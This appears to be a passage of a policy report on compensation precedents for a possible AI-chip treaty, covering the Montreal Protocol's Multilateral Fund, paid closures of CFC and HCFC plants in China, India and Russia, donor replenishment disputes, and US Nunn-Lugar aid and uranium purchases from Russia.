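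The Committee has replaced detailed calculations with fixed sums for countries that use only small amounts of HFCs to service existing equipment. A country that uses less than 15 tonnes a year for servicing can receive $135,000 for its first 10 percent cut, and one that uses between 300 and 360 tonnes can receive $360,000. This saves the expense of auditing thousands of repair shops, but it will give some countries more than they need and others less.

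### Which companies and equipment qualify

A cut-off date prevents companies from building new capacity in order to be paid for converting it. For CFCs and the other early substances, the Fund does not pay for capacity installed after 25 July 1995. For HCFCs the date is 21 September 2007, the day the parties agreed to speed up the phase-out. A 2009 UNEP report shows that the Committee was still debating the cut-off date then, so new lines that companies had built in the meantime might not qualify.

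The HFC rules are looser, with a cut-off of 1 January 2020 for most Article 5 countries and 1 January 2024 for a smaller group that includes India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. A factory that installed HFC equipment in 2019 can therefore receive money to replace it, although its owners could have known since October 2016, when governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, that the treaty would restrict HFCs. If the hypothetical refrigerator maker had added half its capacity in 2021 in a country with the earlier cut-off, only 20 of its 40 tonnes would count, and its maximum grant would fall to $330,000.

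The Fund can pay for the same company to convert twice. Many companies switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs with the Fund's help, before the treaty restricted HFCs. The Fund's Executive Committee now treats them like companies converting for the first time. It also pays again if a company switched to a less harmful HFC because nothing better was available. These rules protect companies that complied early, but they make the total cost harder to predict because a substitute that is acceptable today may need replacing later.

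Foreign ownership reduces a grant because the Fund exists to help developing countries. The Committee's practice is to pay only the share of a project's cost that corresponds to local ownership. If a foreign company owned 40 percent of the refrigerator maker, a grant of $660,000 would shrink to $396,000. Under the HFC rules, a company wholly or partly owned by a multinational also cannot claim the higher small-company rate, even if the multinational comes from an Article 5 country. In the 12-tonne example, the maximum would drop from $261,360 to $198,000 before any deduction for foreign ownership.

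The Committee also reduces grants to companies that sell much of their output to developed countries. Otherwise the Fund would subsidize goods for the countries that are supposed to pay for the phase-out. A newer rule prevents two countries from claiming money for the same HFCs. Some companies mix HFCs into polyols, the liquids used to make foam, and export the mixture. The Committee subtracts the exported HFCs from the exporting country's eligible consumption, because the importing country can ask for money to stop using them.

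Under the conversion rules, companies receive little or nothing for idle equipment. The maximum grant depends on how many kilograms of chemical a company uses, so a second production line that has stood unused for years does not increase it. When the Fund pays to close chemical plants, however, the Indicative List allows payment for idleness caused by the treaty, and in one large agreement with China the Fund also paid to retire plants that were already idle.

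The Fund also does not pay companies to replace a use that the treaty still permits. For example, countries with very hot climates may have exemptions for some HFC air conditioners, and the Fund does not pay to replace those HFCs until the exemption ends.

### Paying chemical companies to close their plants

A refrigerator maker can switch to a different chemical, but a company that shuts a CFC plant may lose its whole business. The Fund's current rules for HFC producers therefore cover lost profit, compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling plants. The Committee has not set standard rates for these payments and will decide them case by case after countries officially report their production.

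Three agreements with the Fund and one separate program in Russia show how this has worked for earlier chemicals.

| Agreement | Who paid | Amount | What it covered | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, CFCs (1999) | Multilateral Fund | $150 million | About 47,000 tonnes of annual production | Ten years |
| India, CFCs (1999) | Multilateral Fund | $82 million | About 22,600 tonnes of annual production | Annual ceilings, falling to zero in 2010 |
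| Russia, CFCs and halons (1998) | Ten governments and the Global Environment Facility | $26 million | About 140,000 tonnes of annual capacity | Production ended in 2000 |
| China, HCFCs (2013) | Multilateral Fund | Up to $385 million | Production for restricted uses and idle capacity | Stages to 2030 |

#### CFCs in China and India

In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China, then the world's largest CFC producer, $150 million to close all its CFC plants over ten years, the environmental news service edie reported. The Fund reached a similar agreement with India later that year. edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* quotes an Indian government statement that the $82 million was all India would get from the Fund for ending production. A fixed total gave the government a reason to close plants cheaply, and it prevented producers from making a new claim each time the treaty required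 another cut.

Neither government had to close every plant at once. The Indian agreement capped national production each year, and companies received compensation for staying within the cap. The World Bank ran the project, and its information document, *India* (2001), refers to annual quotas, independent audits and a verification process. Payment depended on how much companies actually produced, which inspectors can measure much more easily than lost profit.

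The recipients helped design these agreements. A 1999 UNEP report lists Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy and the United States as the members of the subgroup that negotiated them. China and India therefore helped draft rules for payments to their own companies, although the full Executive Committee, where donors and recipients had equal votes, had to approve the result. India also chaired the Committee when its government announced the $82 million.

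Based on the baseline output in the table, China received about $3.20 for each kilogram of annual CFC production it closed, and India about $3.60. The similar rates suggest that negotiators paid roughly by the tonne and did not try to value each factory. The Fund paid about $11.90 per kilogram to convert refrigeration companies and about $6.40 to convert foam makers, based on UNEP's totals for all projects since 1991, weighted by how much harm each chemical does to the ozone layer. The comparison makes closures look slightly cheaper than they were, because companies that used CFCs also had to convert once the supply had gone.

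By 2007 China had closed its CFC plants, apart from a small amount of production for medical inhalers. According to the World Bank (2013), China shut down its CFC and halon capacity nearly three years ahead of schedule. The Bank managed the Fund's closure program in China and had an interest in presenting it as a success, but the early closure is consistent with the production cuts China reported under the treaty.

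In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, had risen since about 2012, when new production should have been close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. TEAP (2019) investigated the possible sources, including illegal production. Under the agreements, the Fund had paid to close the plants that the government had declared, but somebody had probably started making CFC-11 in undeclared plants. Emissions have since fallen.

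Scientists found the problem because CFC-11 escapes into the air and monitoring stations can measure it. A hidden cluster of AI chips would leave no comparable trace. Even for chemicals, the monitoring network has gaps, and in July 2026 the Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve it.

#### HCFCs in China

HCFCs had replaced many CFCs, so the success of the first phase-out helped create the need for a second. China had more than 90 percent of the HCFC production capacity in developing countries, according to the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), an environmental law group in Washington. In 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives the maximum as $380 million.

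Even the full $385 million is small beside the likely cost of AI chips, at about a seventh of the $2.8 billion calculated above for buying out small clusters outside the United States and China. Over the 17 years to 2030, it averages about $23 million a year for the entire HCFC industry of the world's largest producer.

The agreement pays China to retire idle surplus capacity as well as working plants. Without payment for the idle plants, owners could have restarted them when prices rose. But the payment also rewards companies for having built more than they needed. The cost of preventing a restart depends on how much capacity exists, while the owner's loss depends on how much of its output could have been sold, so the two amounts can differ greatly.

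Chemical companies use large quantities of HCFCs as feedstock, a raw material for making other products, and the Protocol does not limit this use. A company could therefore take money to close a plant that served the refrigeration market and then run the same plant to make feedstock. CFCs raised the same problem to a smaller extent. To prevent this, China agreed that plants receiving money would not switch to feedstock, and that it would dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for restricted uses, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. The Committee still receives reports on China's feedstock production, because the same chemical can go to either use.

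The Fund granted $95 million for the first stage, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014). *China announces major cuts in industrial production of ozone depleting substances*, a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, names five companies that took part in the first closures. By the time China was preparing the second stage, nine closure contracts were in place, and production in 2015 was 85 percent of the maximum the agreement allowed. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* credits the project with helping China freeze production in 2013 and cut it by 10 percent in 2015.

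The same document shows how long money can take to reach companies. The World Bank had paid out more than 96 percent of the grant, but the Chinese government office that managed it had passed on only 66 percent to the companies. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since the office could withhold payment until a company had done the work. The delay would matter more for a chip fund, because a university that lost its cluster on the first day of a treaty might wait years for compensation while the national agency held the money.

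### Why other donors paid for Russia's closures

Russia was one of the world's largest producers of CFCs and halons, but the treaty classed it as a developed country, so it had to stop early and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. It had accepted those terms as part of the Soviet Union. After the Soviet economy collapsed, Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it would need four more years.

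The money came instead from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, which had begun to help former communist countries with the phase-out. It first paid Russian companies to stop using the chemicals. The World Bank's evaluation, *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004), explains why this was not enough. Users had little reason to convert while Russian plants sold cheap CFCs, and the plants would go on selling unless somebody paid them to stop. The plants also supplied neighboring countries that were trying to end their own use.

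In October 1998, donors agreed on a separate program to close all seven Russian producers. Ten governments planned to give $19 million, including $6 million from the United States and $3.4 million from the United Kingdom, and the GEF was to bring the total to $27 million. The final cost was $26.2 million. The donors aimed only to "partially compensate" the producers, according to the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999), which sets out the terms.

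Each producer had to write a detailed closure plan, which independent experts reviewed. No company could receive any money until all seven had signed. They would then share 30 percent of the money, and would receive the other 70 percent only after inspectors confirmed that every plant in the country had closed for good. If any producer failed to close, or anyone in Russia began producing the chemicals again, the government would have to repay what it had received. Companies also had to repay their grants if they broke the terms.

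Under these conditions, if one company had refused to close, the other six would have lost most of their money, so they and the government had a strong reason to pressure it. The arrangement also gave each producer some power to hold up the others. It worked with seven companies and a government ready to ban production by law, but it would be much harder to manage with thousands of chip owners.

Production stopped at the end of 2000, and the capacity was permanently closed by mid-2001. The donors paid the balance after verification, and the World Bank agreed to monitor the sites for five more years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. The evaluation calls the closure highly successful and the most cost-effective international effort of its kind. The companies used some of the money to develop new products, including substitutes for the chemicals they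 had stopped making.

The price was very low partly because the plants were worth little. They could make about 140,000 tonnes a year but made about 14,000 in 1998. Altaichimprom in Siberia produced 384 tonnes in 1997, about 1 percent of its capacity. The program cost about $0.20 per kilogram of annual capacity it closed, but $0.90 per kilogram of actual production in the last year. China and India received more than three times as much per kilogram for CFC plants that served growing markets.

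Even the $0.90 is a doubtful measure of value for money, because Russian production doubled between the donors' agreement and the closure, reaching about 19,000 tonnes in 1999 and 29,000 in 2000. On 1998 production, the cost would have been about $1.85 per kilogram. The evaluation gives no reason for the increase. Producers may have been filling orders from customers who knew that supply would end, and they received no extra money under the agreement for producing more. A deadline announced two years ahead can encourage owners to use a plant as much as possible before it closes.

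The World Bank rated the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory and doubted that Moscow would keep the staff and rules needed to control the remaining chemicals. The part of the program that helped companies stop using these chemicals also had failures. Altaivitaminy, a maker of medical aerosols, accepted new equipment but kept using an ozone-depleting propellant, and the Bank concluded that at least some of the money should be recovered. Chemical producers had less opportunity to do this because donors withheld most of the payment until the plants had closed.

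## Who pays into the Multilateral Fund, and does the money keep coming?

Forty-nine countries pay into the Multilateral Fund. Five of them, the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France, provide about 59 percent of the money. From 1994 to 2026 the contributing countries promised between $400 million and $526 million for every three-year period, and they seem to have paid most of it. In November 2026 they cut the promise for the next period to $360 million, although an expert panel had estimated the need at more than three times that amount.

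### How the payers divide the bill

Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol requires countries outside Article 5 to pay into the Fund. It bases their shares on the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's regular budget among its members mainly by national income. Article 5 countries account for about 35 percent of that scale, so the Fund's treasurer raises the other countries' shares to total 100 percent.

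The United States pays 22 percent of the UN budget, and the other 48 countries that pay into the Fund together pay about 43 percent. If the treasurer scaled up these shares equally to cover the whole Fund, the United States would pay 34 percent of it. But no country may contribute more than 22 percent, so the other 48 divide the remaining 78 percent in proportion to their UN shares. Each of them pays about 1.8 times its UN percentage. Japan, for example, pays 12.6 percent instead of the 10.7 percent it would pay without the cap.

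The table lists the ten largest shares for 2027–2029 from *Scale of assessments, rates of exchange and average inflation rates* (2026), which the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, prepared for the latest negotiations. Each dollar amount is that share of the $360 million that governments later agreed on.

| Country | Share of UN budget | Share of the Fund | Payment over three years |
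|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 22.0% | $79.2 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | 12.6% | $45.5 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | 10.4% | $37.4 million |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | 7.3% | $26.2 million |
| France | 3.9% | 7.0% | $25.3 million |
| Italy | 2.8% | 5.1% | $18.5 million |
| Canada | 2.5% | 4.6% | $16.7 million |
| Russia | 2.1% | 3.8% | $13.7 million |
| Australia | 2.0% | 3.7% | $13.4 million |
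| Spain | 1.9% | 3.5% | $12.4 million |

The smallest payer, the Holy See, owes about $6,500.

A country can spend up to 20 percent of its contribution on its own projects in developing countries, provided that the projects help those countries comply with the treaty and cover agreed incremental costs. Germany could therefore run projects worth about $7.5 million and pay the other $29.9 million to the Fund.

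Countries can also pay in their own currency at a fixed exchange rate, an option that governments introduced in 1999 to make payment easier and more punctual. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) would continue this option for 2027–2029, using average rates for the first half of 2026. Countries could not switch currencies during the three years, and those with inflation of 10 percent or more could not use the option, which would exclude Kazakhstan.

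A fixed exchange rate moves the currency risk from the payer to the Fund. At the rate for 2027–2029, Japan would owe about ¥7.2 billion. If the yen then weakened from 158 to 175 per dollar, Japan would owe the same amount in yen, but the Fund would receive $41 million instead of $45.5 million.

### Why China still receives money

China has the world's second-largest economy and pays about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, yet it is not required to contribute to the Multilateral Fund. The Fund has agreed to pay China up to $535 million to close CFC and HCFC plants.

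China keeps its Article 5 status because the treaty sets no income limit and bases eligibility on how much of the original controlled substances a country used per person when it joined, or at any time before 1999. The threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person a year favored countries with large populations. With about 1.2 billion people in the 1990s, China could have used about 360,000 tonnes a year and still qualified. At the time of its 1999 agreement, it produced about 47,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, or 0.04 kilograms per person.

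The resulting list of payers no longer matches countries' wealth, if it ever did. It includes Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Ukraine but not Qatar, Kuwait or the United Arab Emirates, which are Article 5 countries.

Governments can change a country's status by joint decision. In 2026, for example, Palestine submitted a draft decision that would make it an Article 5 country, eligible for support. But the Protocol's parties had never needed a vote to settle a question, so in practice China would probably have to agree to its own reclassification. China would have little reason to agree, because Article 5 status brings later deadlines as well as money.

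If China became a payer, its share would reach the 22 percent cap, like that of the United States. China would pay about $79 million over three years, and Japan's share would fall from 12.6 to about 9.1 percent. Article 10 also encourages contributions from countries that do not have to pay, but China has not been added to the scale of contributions.

Some governments have instead tried to limit what China receives. At talks in Bangkok in July 2026, one suggested that the expert panel use different cost assumptions for the largest consumer of the chemicals, presumably China, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). China opposed any special method for individual countries.

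A permanent list of payers for a chip fund could become outdated much sooner, because a country can build large data centers within a few years. The Montreal Protocol also uses one list to determine both how long a country has to comply and whether it needs help to pay. A chip treaty could decide these separately.

### What the expert panel estimated

Every three years, governments ask TEAP, the treaty's expert panel, to estimate how much money developing countries will need, and then negotiate a replenishment of the Fund. Before the panel starts work, donor and developing countries bargain over its instructions. They agreed on the instructions for 2027–2029 in Nairobi in November 2025, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*. The panel had to estimate the cost of complying with the treaty independently of the Fund's own business plan, and to use historical costs for manufacturers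 as well as the maximum grants that the Fund allows.

The panel's first estimate, in May 2026, was between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) divides the estimate as follows.

| Purpose | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFC use and production | $451 million | $573 million |
| Reducing HFCs | $702–781 million | $970–1,053 million |
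| National ozone offices and standing costs | $129 million | $129 million |
| Total | $1,282–1,361 million | $1,672–1,755 million |

About $270 million of the $390 million gap between the low and high estimates comes from timing, because the panel assumed gradual funding for HFC projects in the low case and early funding in the high case. Most of the rest depends on whether the panel used historical costs or the Fund's maximum grants for HCFC manufacturers. The panel told governments that they could move money between this period and the next two, so a smaller package could postpone costs without removing them.

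It later revised the total to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from the Kigali negotiations. It expected the Fund to need another $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600–700 million for 2033–2035.

### What payers and recipients argued

In Bangkok, donor countries criticized the panel's estimate. Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted the panel to use countries' actual consumption of the chemicals and to compare earlier requests with what the Fund had spent. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States complained that the panel was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". Australia and the United States argued that the previous package had far exceeded what recipients needed. New Zealand, with US support, complained that overestimates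 left large sums to roll over into the next period.

The dispute about consumption has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose a country has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes of HFCs and must cut to 900, but uses only 700. It already complies, but the panel calculated cuts from the baseline, so its method would count the cost of removing 100 tonnes. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the payers some support, reporting that HFC consumption in Article 5 countries began falling in 2023 and that almost all of them have met their first targets. But demand for air conditioning is growing quickly, so a country below its limit today may not stay there without help.

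Japan questioned the assumption that all 19 Article 5 countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it, and the panel admitted that the assumption was optimistic. The US proposed estimating HFC costs from earlier HCFC projects. The panel had already considered this approach and dropped it because the limited evidence showed that HFC conversions cost more.

Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted a replenishment that matched the panel's figures. Others thought the figures were too low. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia asked the panel to include digital tools and the recovery of used refrigerants, which it had discussed but left out of the total. Cuba and several Pacific island states pointed out that small consumers have high fixed costs. The panel agreed that little of their grants would be left after those costs and technician training.

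### What they agreed in Kigali

Governments agreed in Kigali on 7 November 2026 to a package of $695 million, of which $360 million was new contributions and $335 million was carried over, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The total is 57 percent of the panel's revised low estimate and 41 percent of its high one.

The previous package, $965 million for 2024–2026, was the largest ever. Of the $270 million fall, $166 million comes from lower new contributions and $104 million from less leftover money and interest. The 2024–2026 total was unusually high because governments had postponed using $246 million from 2018–2020 until after 2023, so the next total would probably have been lower even without the dispute over needs.

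The amount carried over suggests that the Fund has been spending slowly. If all $335 million was unspent, the Fund used only about $630 million of its $965 million budget. It approved $111.3 million at its mid-2026 meeting, and at two such meetings a year it would use about $670 million over three years. The $695 million package is therefore close to the Fund's recent spending, while the panel estimated the cost of compliance.

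Slow HFC planning may explain part of the gap. By October 2026 the Fund had approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, a quarter of the panel's lowest estimate for HFC work over the next three years alone. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had urged the Fund's Executive Committee to spend more, arguing that the underspending "does not represent prudence, it represents missed opportunities" (EIA, 2025).

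However, the Fund may not yet have received all of the $335 million. In the draft decision, the carry-over includes "anticipated contributions due" from 2024–2026, some of which may be late.

The carry-over also gives payers an incentive to delay projects. They hold half the votes on the Executive Committee, and money the committee does not spend in one period reduces what they have to contribute in the next. There is no evidence that payers delayed projects for this reason, but a chip fund with the same rules would create the same incentive.

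The Ozone Secretariat described the package as adequate. But many delegates thought it did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. Rwanda's environment minister had asked for an "adequate and predictable" replenishment earlier in the week.

### Have countries paid what they promised?

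Contributing countries have promised $5.2 billion in new money for 1991 to 2026. The headline budgets add up to $6.3 billion, but that total counts leftover money again each time it rolls over. The table separates new money from leftover money, using TEAP's figures up to 2026.

| Period | New contributions | Carry-over and interest | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $240 million | – | $240 million |
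| 1994–1996 | $455 million | $55 million | $510 million |
| 1997–1999 | $466 million | $74 million | $540 million |
| 2000–2002 | $440 million | $36 million | $476 million |
| 2003–2005 | $474 million | $99 million | $573 million |
| 2006–2008 | $400 million | $70 million | $470 million |
| 2009–2011 | $400 million | $90 million | $490 million |
| 2012–2014 | $400 million | $50 million | $450 million |
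| 2015–2017 | $438 million | $70 million | $508 million |
| 2018–2020 | $500 million | $40 million | $540 million |
| 2021–2023 | $475 million | $65 million | $540 million |
| 2024–2026 | $526 million | $439 million | $965 million |
| 2027–2029 | $360 million | $335 million | $695 million |

Promised contributions stayed steady in dollars for 33 years, through several recessions and changes of government, but inflation reduced their value. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, so the $360 million for 2027–2029 will buy less than half of what the $455 million for 1994–1996 did.

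Some early contributions were never paid. In 1996 countries still owed $151 million, or 22 percent of all contributions due since 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*. Much of this was merely late, and the Fund expected to receive $66.7 million of the $86.4 million outstanding for 1996. The other $64.7 million was about 12 percent of what countries owed for 1991–1995, and the Fund expected to recover only $1.4 million of it.

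Former communist countries probably owed much of the unpaid money. In 1992 governments adopted a decision on the "temporary difficulties" of Hungary, Bulgaria and Poland, and a year later they extended it to other economies in transition. Russia was also listed as a contributor. Income-based shares adjust slowly when a country's income falls suddenly.

The Fund's totals allow a rough estimate of how much has gone unpaid since then. The Fund had approved $4.38 billion by the end of 2025, and the total would reach about $4.6 billion if both 2026 meetings approved as much as the mid-year one. That sum and the $335 million carried forward account for all but about $360 million of the promised contributions and recorded interest. The remainder would have to be unpaid contributions, the Fund's own running costs and exchange-rate losses. Even if all of it were unpaid contributions, that would be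 7 percent of what payers promised.

Payment is less certain than this record might suggest, because little compels countries to pay. In the draft decision for Kigali, the parties only "urge" one another to pay in full and as early as possible. EnviroNews Nigeria reported that in the last hours of the 2023 negotiations, some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding, though governments still agreed on the record package. A separate trust fund, with a budget of about $5.8 million for 2027, pays for the treaty's secretariat and is expected to receive only 70 to 80 percent of its contributions.

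Contributing countries have usually paid what they agreed to pay. But they negotiate a new amount every three years, while recipients' obligations under the Kigali Amendment continue well into the 2030s. Chemical users can slow their conversions if the next replenishment is smaller, but a university that surrendered its chips in the first months of an AI treaty would have nothing left to withhold. It would need to be paid before the contributing countries could reconsider.

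## Why did the United States pay to dismantle Soviet weapons?

The United States paid because its leaders feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons, and because the states that replaced it had little money to guard or dismantle them. Congress had authorized more than $6.4 billion by 2003, and the total probably reached about $15 billion by 2013. Most of the aid came as equipment and services from American companies. It covered the cost of securing and destroying weapons but did not compensate the owners for the weapons' value. The United States bought weapons uranium, which had a market price, in a separate deal that may have earned Russia even more.

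### How the program began

When the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, it had more than 11,000 nuclear warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A failed coup in Moscow that August had already raised doubts about who would control them. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed that the United States pay to secure and destroy the weapons, warning that somebody might seize, steal, sell or use them, according to *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014), a report by Congress's research service.

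Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev had asked for Western help, and the Senate approved the Nunn–Lugar proposal by 86 votes to 8, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticized the program. Congress attached it to *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), a law on conventional forces in Europe. The law let the president take up to $400 million from the Defense Department's existing budget. William Perry, who later became defense secretary, called the program "defense by other means", a description that helps explain why senators who disliked foreign aid could vote for it.

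The president had to certify that each recipient was committed to investing substantially in the work, letting the United States verify the destruction, and not reusing the nuclear material in new weapons. Each recipient also had to be committed to complying with arms control agreements and respecting human rights. Congress wanted the program to use American technology and technicians where feasible, and it allowed the president to ask for repayment in oil, minerals or industrial goods.

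Eight months after the law passed, government agencies had still not tied most of the $400 million to specific projects, according to *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), testimony by GAO, Congress's audit office. They first had to negotiate with Russian officials about what to do. The MIRI draft agreement would allow only 120 days to move chips, so a fund would need to settle its payment procedures before the treaty took effect.

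### What the money bought

The Defense Department's part of the effort became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, and the Energy Department ran separate programs to protect nuclear material. The table lists the main items from Nikitin and Woolf's figures.

| Purpose | Funding from Congress | Budget years |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, submarines and bombers | $2.4 billion | 1993–2014 |
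| Moving warheads safely | $0.4 billion | 1992–2011 |
| Protecting warheads in storage (Defense Department only) | $0.8 billion | 1995–2011 |
| Containers and a store for nuclear material | $0.5 billion | 1992–2001 |
| Destroying Russian chemical weapons | About $1 billion | To 2013 |
| Energy Department security for nuclear material, warheads and borders | $6.4 billion | 1993–2014 |

The estimate of about $15 billion for the former Soviet states starts with the $6.4 billion that Congress had authorized for all agencies by 2003 and adds roughly $1 billion a year, the rate of spending in Russia in 2002. The total is rounded down because some of the Energy Department's money went to countries outside the former Soviet Union, where the programs increasingly worked.

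By January 2013 the program had helped to destroy 910 land-based missiles, 695 submarine-launched missiles and 155 heavy bombers. The $2.4 billion works out to about $1.4 million for each missile or bomber, including the cost of destroying silos and submarine launch tubes. The program had also helped to deactivate 7,613 warheads, equal to about two-thirds of the long-range arsenal of 1991. Deactivating a warhead means taking it out of service, so this figure does not show how many Russia took apart.

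The United States also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, such as developing vaccines. In 2000 about 6,800 senior scientists were doing this work, mostly part-time, and the agencies knew little about what they did the rest of the time.

Russia often failed to pay its share. In 1992 it asked for help building a store at Mayak for nuclear material from dismantled warheads. The United States agreed to pay half the estimated cost, up to $275 million, but Russia did not pay the other half, and the Defense Department ended up spending about $335 million on a smaller building. The Energy Department likewise assumed Russia would maintain the cameras, locks and sensors the department installed, then had to budget $171 million to keep them working. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff 2003), testimony for the audit office, named unpaid Russian shares and access as the program's two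 main problems.

### Why American contractors did most of the work

In 1992 the Defense Department mainly bought equipment, such as cranes, cutting tools and vehicles, and gave it to the recipient governments. As projects became larger, it hired American firms to do the dismantling. From 2001 five main contractors, with their subcontractors, carried out most projects, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005).

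Paying contractors made it harder for officials to divert money and gave American companies an interest in the program. But foreign staff and equipment then had to enter some of Russia's most secret sites. The two governments argued for years about taxes, liability and access.

The United States refused to let Russia tax its aid, so contractors needed tax exemptions. Russian officials issued exemptions from value-added tax one transaction at a time, even for monthly telephone and electricity bills. Suppliers had little reason to accept the exemption certificates, which brought extra paperwork. A joint committee of American and Russian experts made these complaints in the National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities*. When Russia reorganized its government in 2004, equipment for a chemical weapons plant got stuck in customs.

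Liability was harder to settle because an accident with nuclear material could cost far more than the project itself. The United States tried to make Russia accept all liability, according to the Arms Control Association. Some Energy Department agreements expired in 2003 because the two sides could not agree on new terms. Russia's parliament, the Duma, did not approve the liability terms in the main agreement, so both governments treated it as provisional, the Arms Control Association reported.

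American law required officials to check that Russia was using the aid as intended. Russia saw site visits as a security risk and objected that its own experts could not visit American sites in return. By 2001 the Russian atomic energy ministry had refused access to 73 percent of the buildings with weapons-usable material in its weapons complex. The Americans sometimes accepted photographs and videotapes instead, or a visit by one member of the project team, or a signed statement from the site's director. Access to warhead stores improved after an agreement in 2003, and two years later Presidents Bush and Putin promised to speed up the security work. By the end of 2008 the Defense and Energy Departments had finished improving security at the 15 sites they had agreed on.

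US conditions on the aid also caused delays. In 2002 the president could not certify that Russia was complying with agreements on chemical and biological weapons, and this put unrelated nuclear projects at risk. Congress had to pass laws that temporarily let the president waive the certification requirement. Human rights conditions held up aid to Belarus.

### Two expensive failures

Russia asked in 1993 for help disposing of fuel from the missiles it was dismantling. The United States agreed to build plants that would turn the fuel and its oxidizer into commercial products, and spent $95.5 million on them. In early 2002 Russian officials revealed that their commercial space program had used the fuel and oxidizer. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) concluded that the plants were useless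 for their intended purpose.

The agreement had not required Russia to hand over the fuel, and it gave the United States neither adequate rights to inspect it nor a remedy if Russia used it. American officials said their Russian counterparts had told them that the space program could not use the fuel. But a 1993 agreement between the two governments let Russia sell rocket launches to foreign customers. The fuel that both sides had treated as waste was becoming more valuable while the plants were being built.

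The United States spent almost $100 million more on designing a plant at Votkinsk to dispose of solid-fuel rocket motors. Local residents protested, and in 2003 the regional government refused a permit for the land. The agreement had not made Russia responsible for getting the permit. A chip treaty that depended on new shared data centers could run into the same problem, because a national government's promise to host one would not guarantee local permission.

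The Defense Department then began dividing projects into phases and writing down what each government had to do before the next phase could start. In 2004 it stopped new construction at a chemical weapons plant for about three months, until Russia dropped a demand for unnecessary changes to a boiler house. These controls made it easier to stop a failing project, but the work still depended on the Russian government's cooperation.

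### Buying uranium instead of paying for disarmament

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. The physicist Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed the idea in 1991. *Looking Back*, by the former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, calls the purchase a commercial deal, in contrast to Nunn–Lugar aid.

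Russia diluted the uranium in its own plants until it was suitable for power stations. At full speed it mixed 30 tonnes of weapons uranium a year with about 870 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium. If the weapons uranium was 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the other material 1.5 percent, the resulting 900 tonnes of fuel contained about 4.5 percent. The American company USEC sold this fuel to power companies. American inspectors monitored the flow through the two pipes carrying uranium into the mixing process and the one carrying the diluted product out, and later installed equipment to do this remotely. Diluting the uranium in Russia kept Russian nuclear workers employed and protected classified information about the composition of the country's weapons material.

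The two sides give different figures for the deal's value. *Megatons to Megawatts*, a page by USEC's successor Centrus, calls it an $8 billion program that cost taxpayers nothing. Pavlov and Rybachenkov report that Russia may have earned as much as $17 billion. Part of the gap probably comes from what each total includes. From 1999 USEC paid only for the enrichment, while Russia kept an equivalent amount of natural uranium and could sell it to other Western companies.

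That arrangement followed a dispute that nearly ended the deal. In 1996 Congress privatized USEC and set strict quotas on sales of the natural uranium in the United States, so USEC could no longer pay for it. Deliveries stopped for more than six months before the governments agreed on the new terms. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) also found that Russia had delayed deliveries partly because it was unhappy with its revenue. Russian nationalists called the price robbery, and in 1999 the Duma considered withdrawing but rejected the idea after government officials argued that the country needed the money. Sales under the deal made up almost 3 percent of the Russian federal government's revenue that year.

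The buyer got useful fuel, which covered about a third of the enrichment American reactors needed, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). Russia completed all 500 tonnes in 2013 but declined to extend the deal because its own nuclear industry wanted the remaining surplus.

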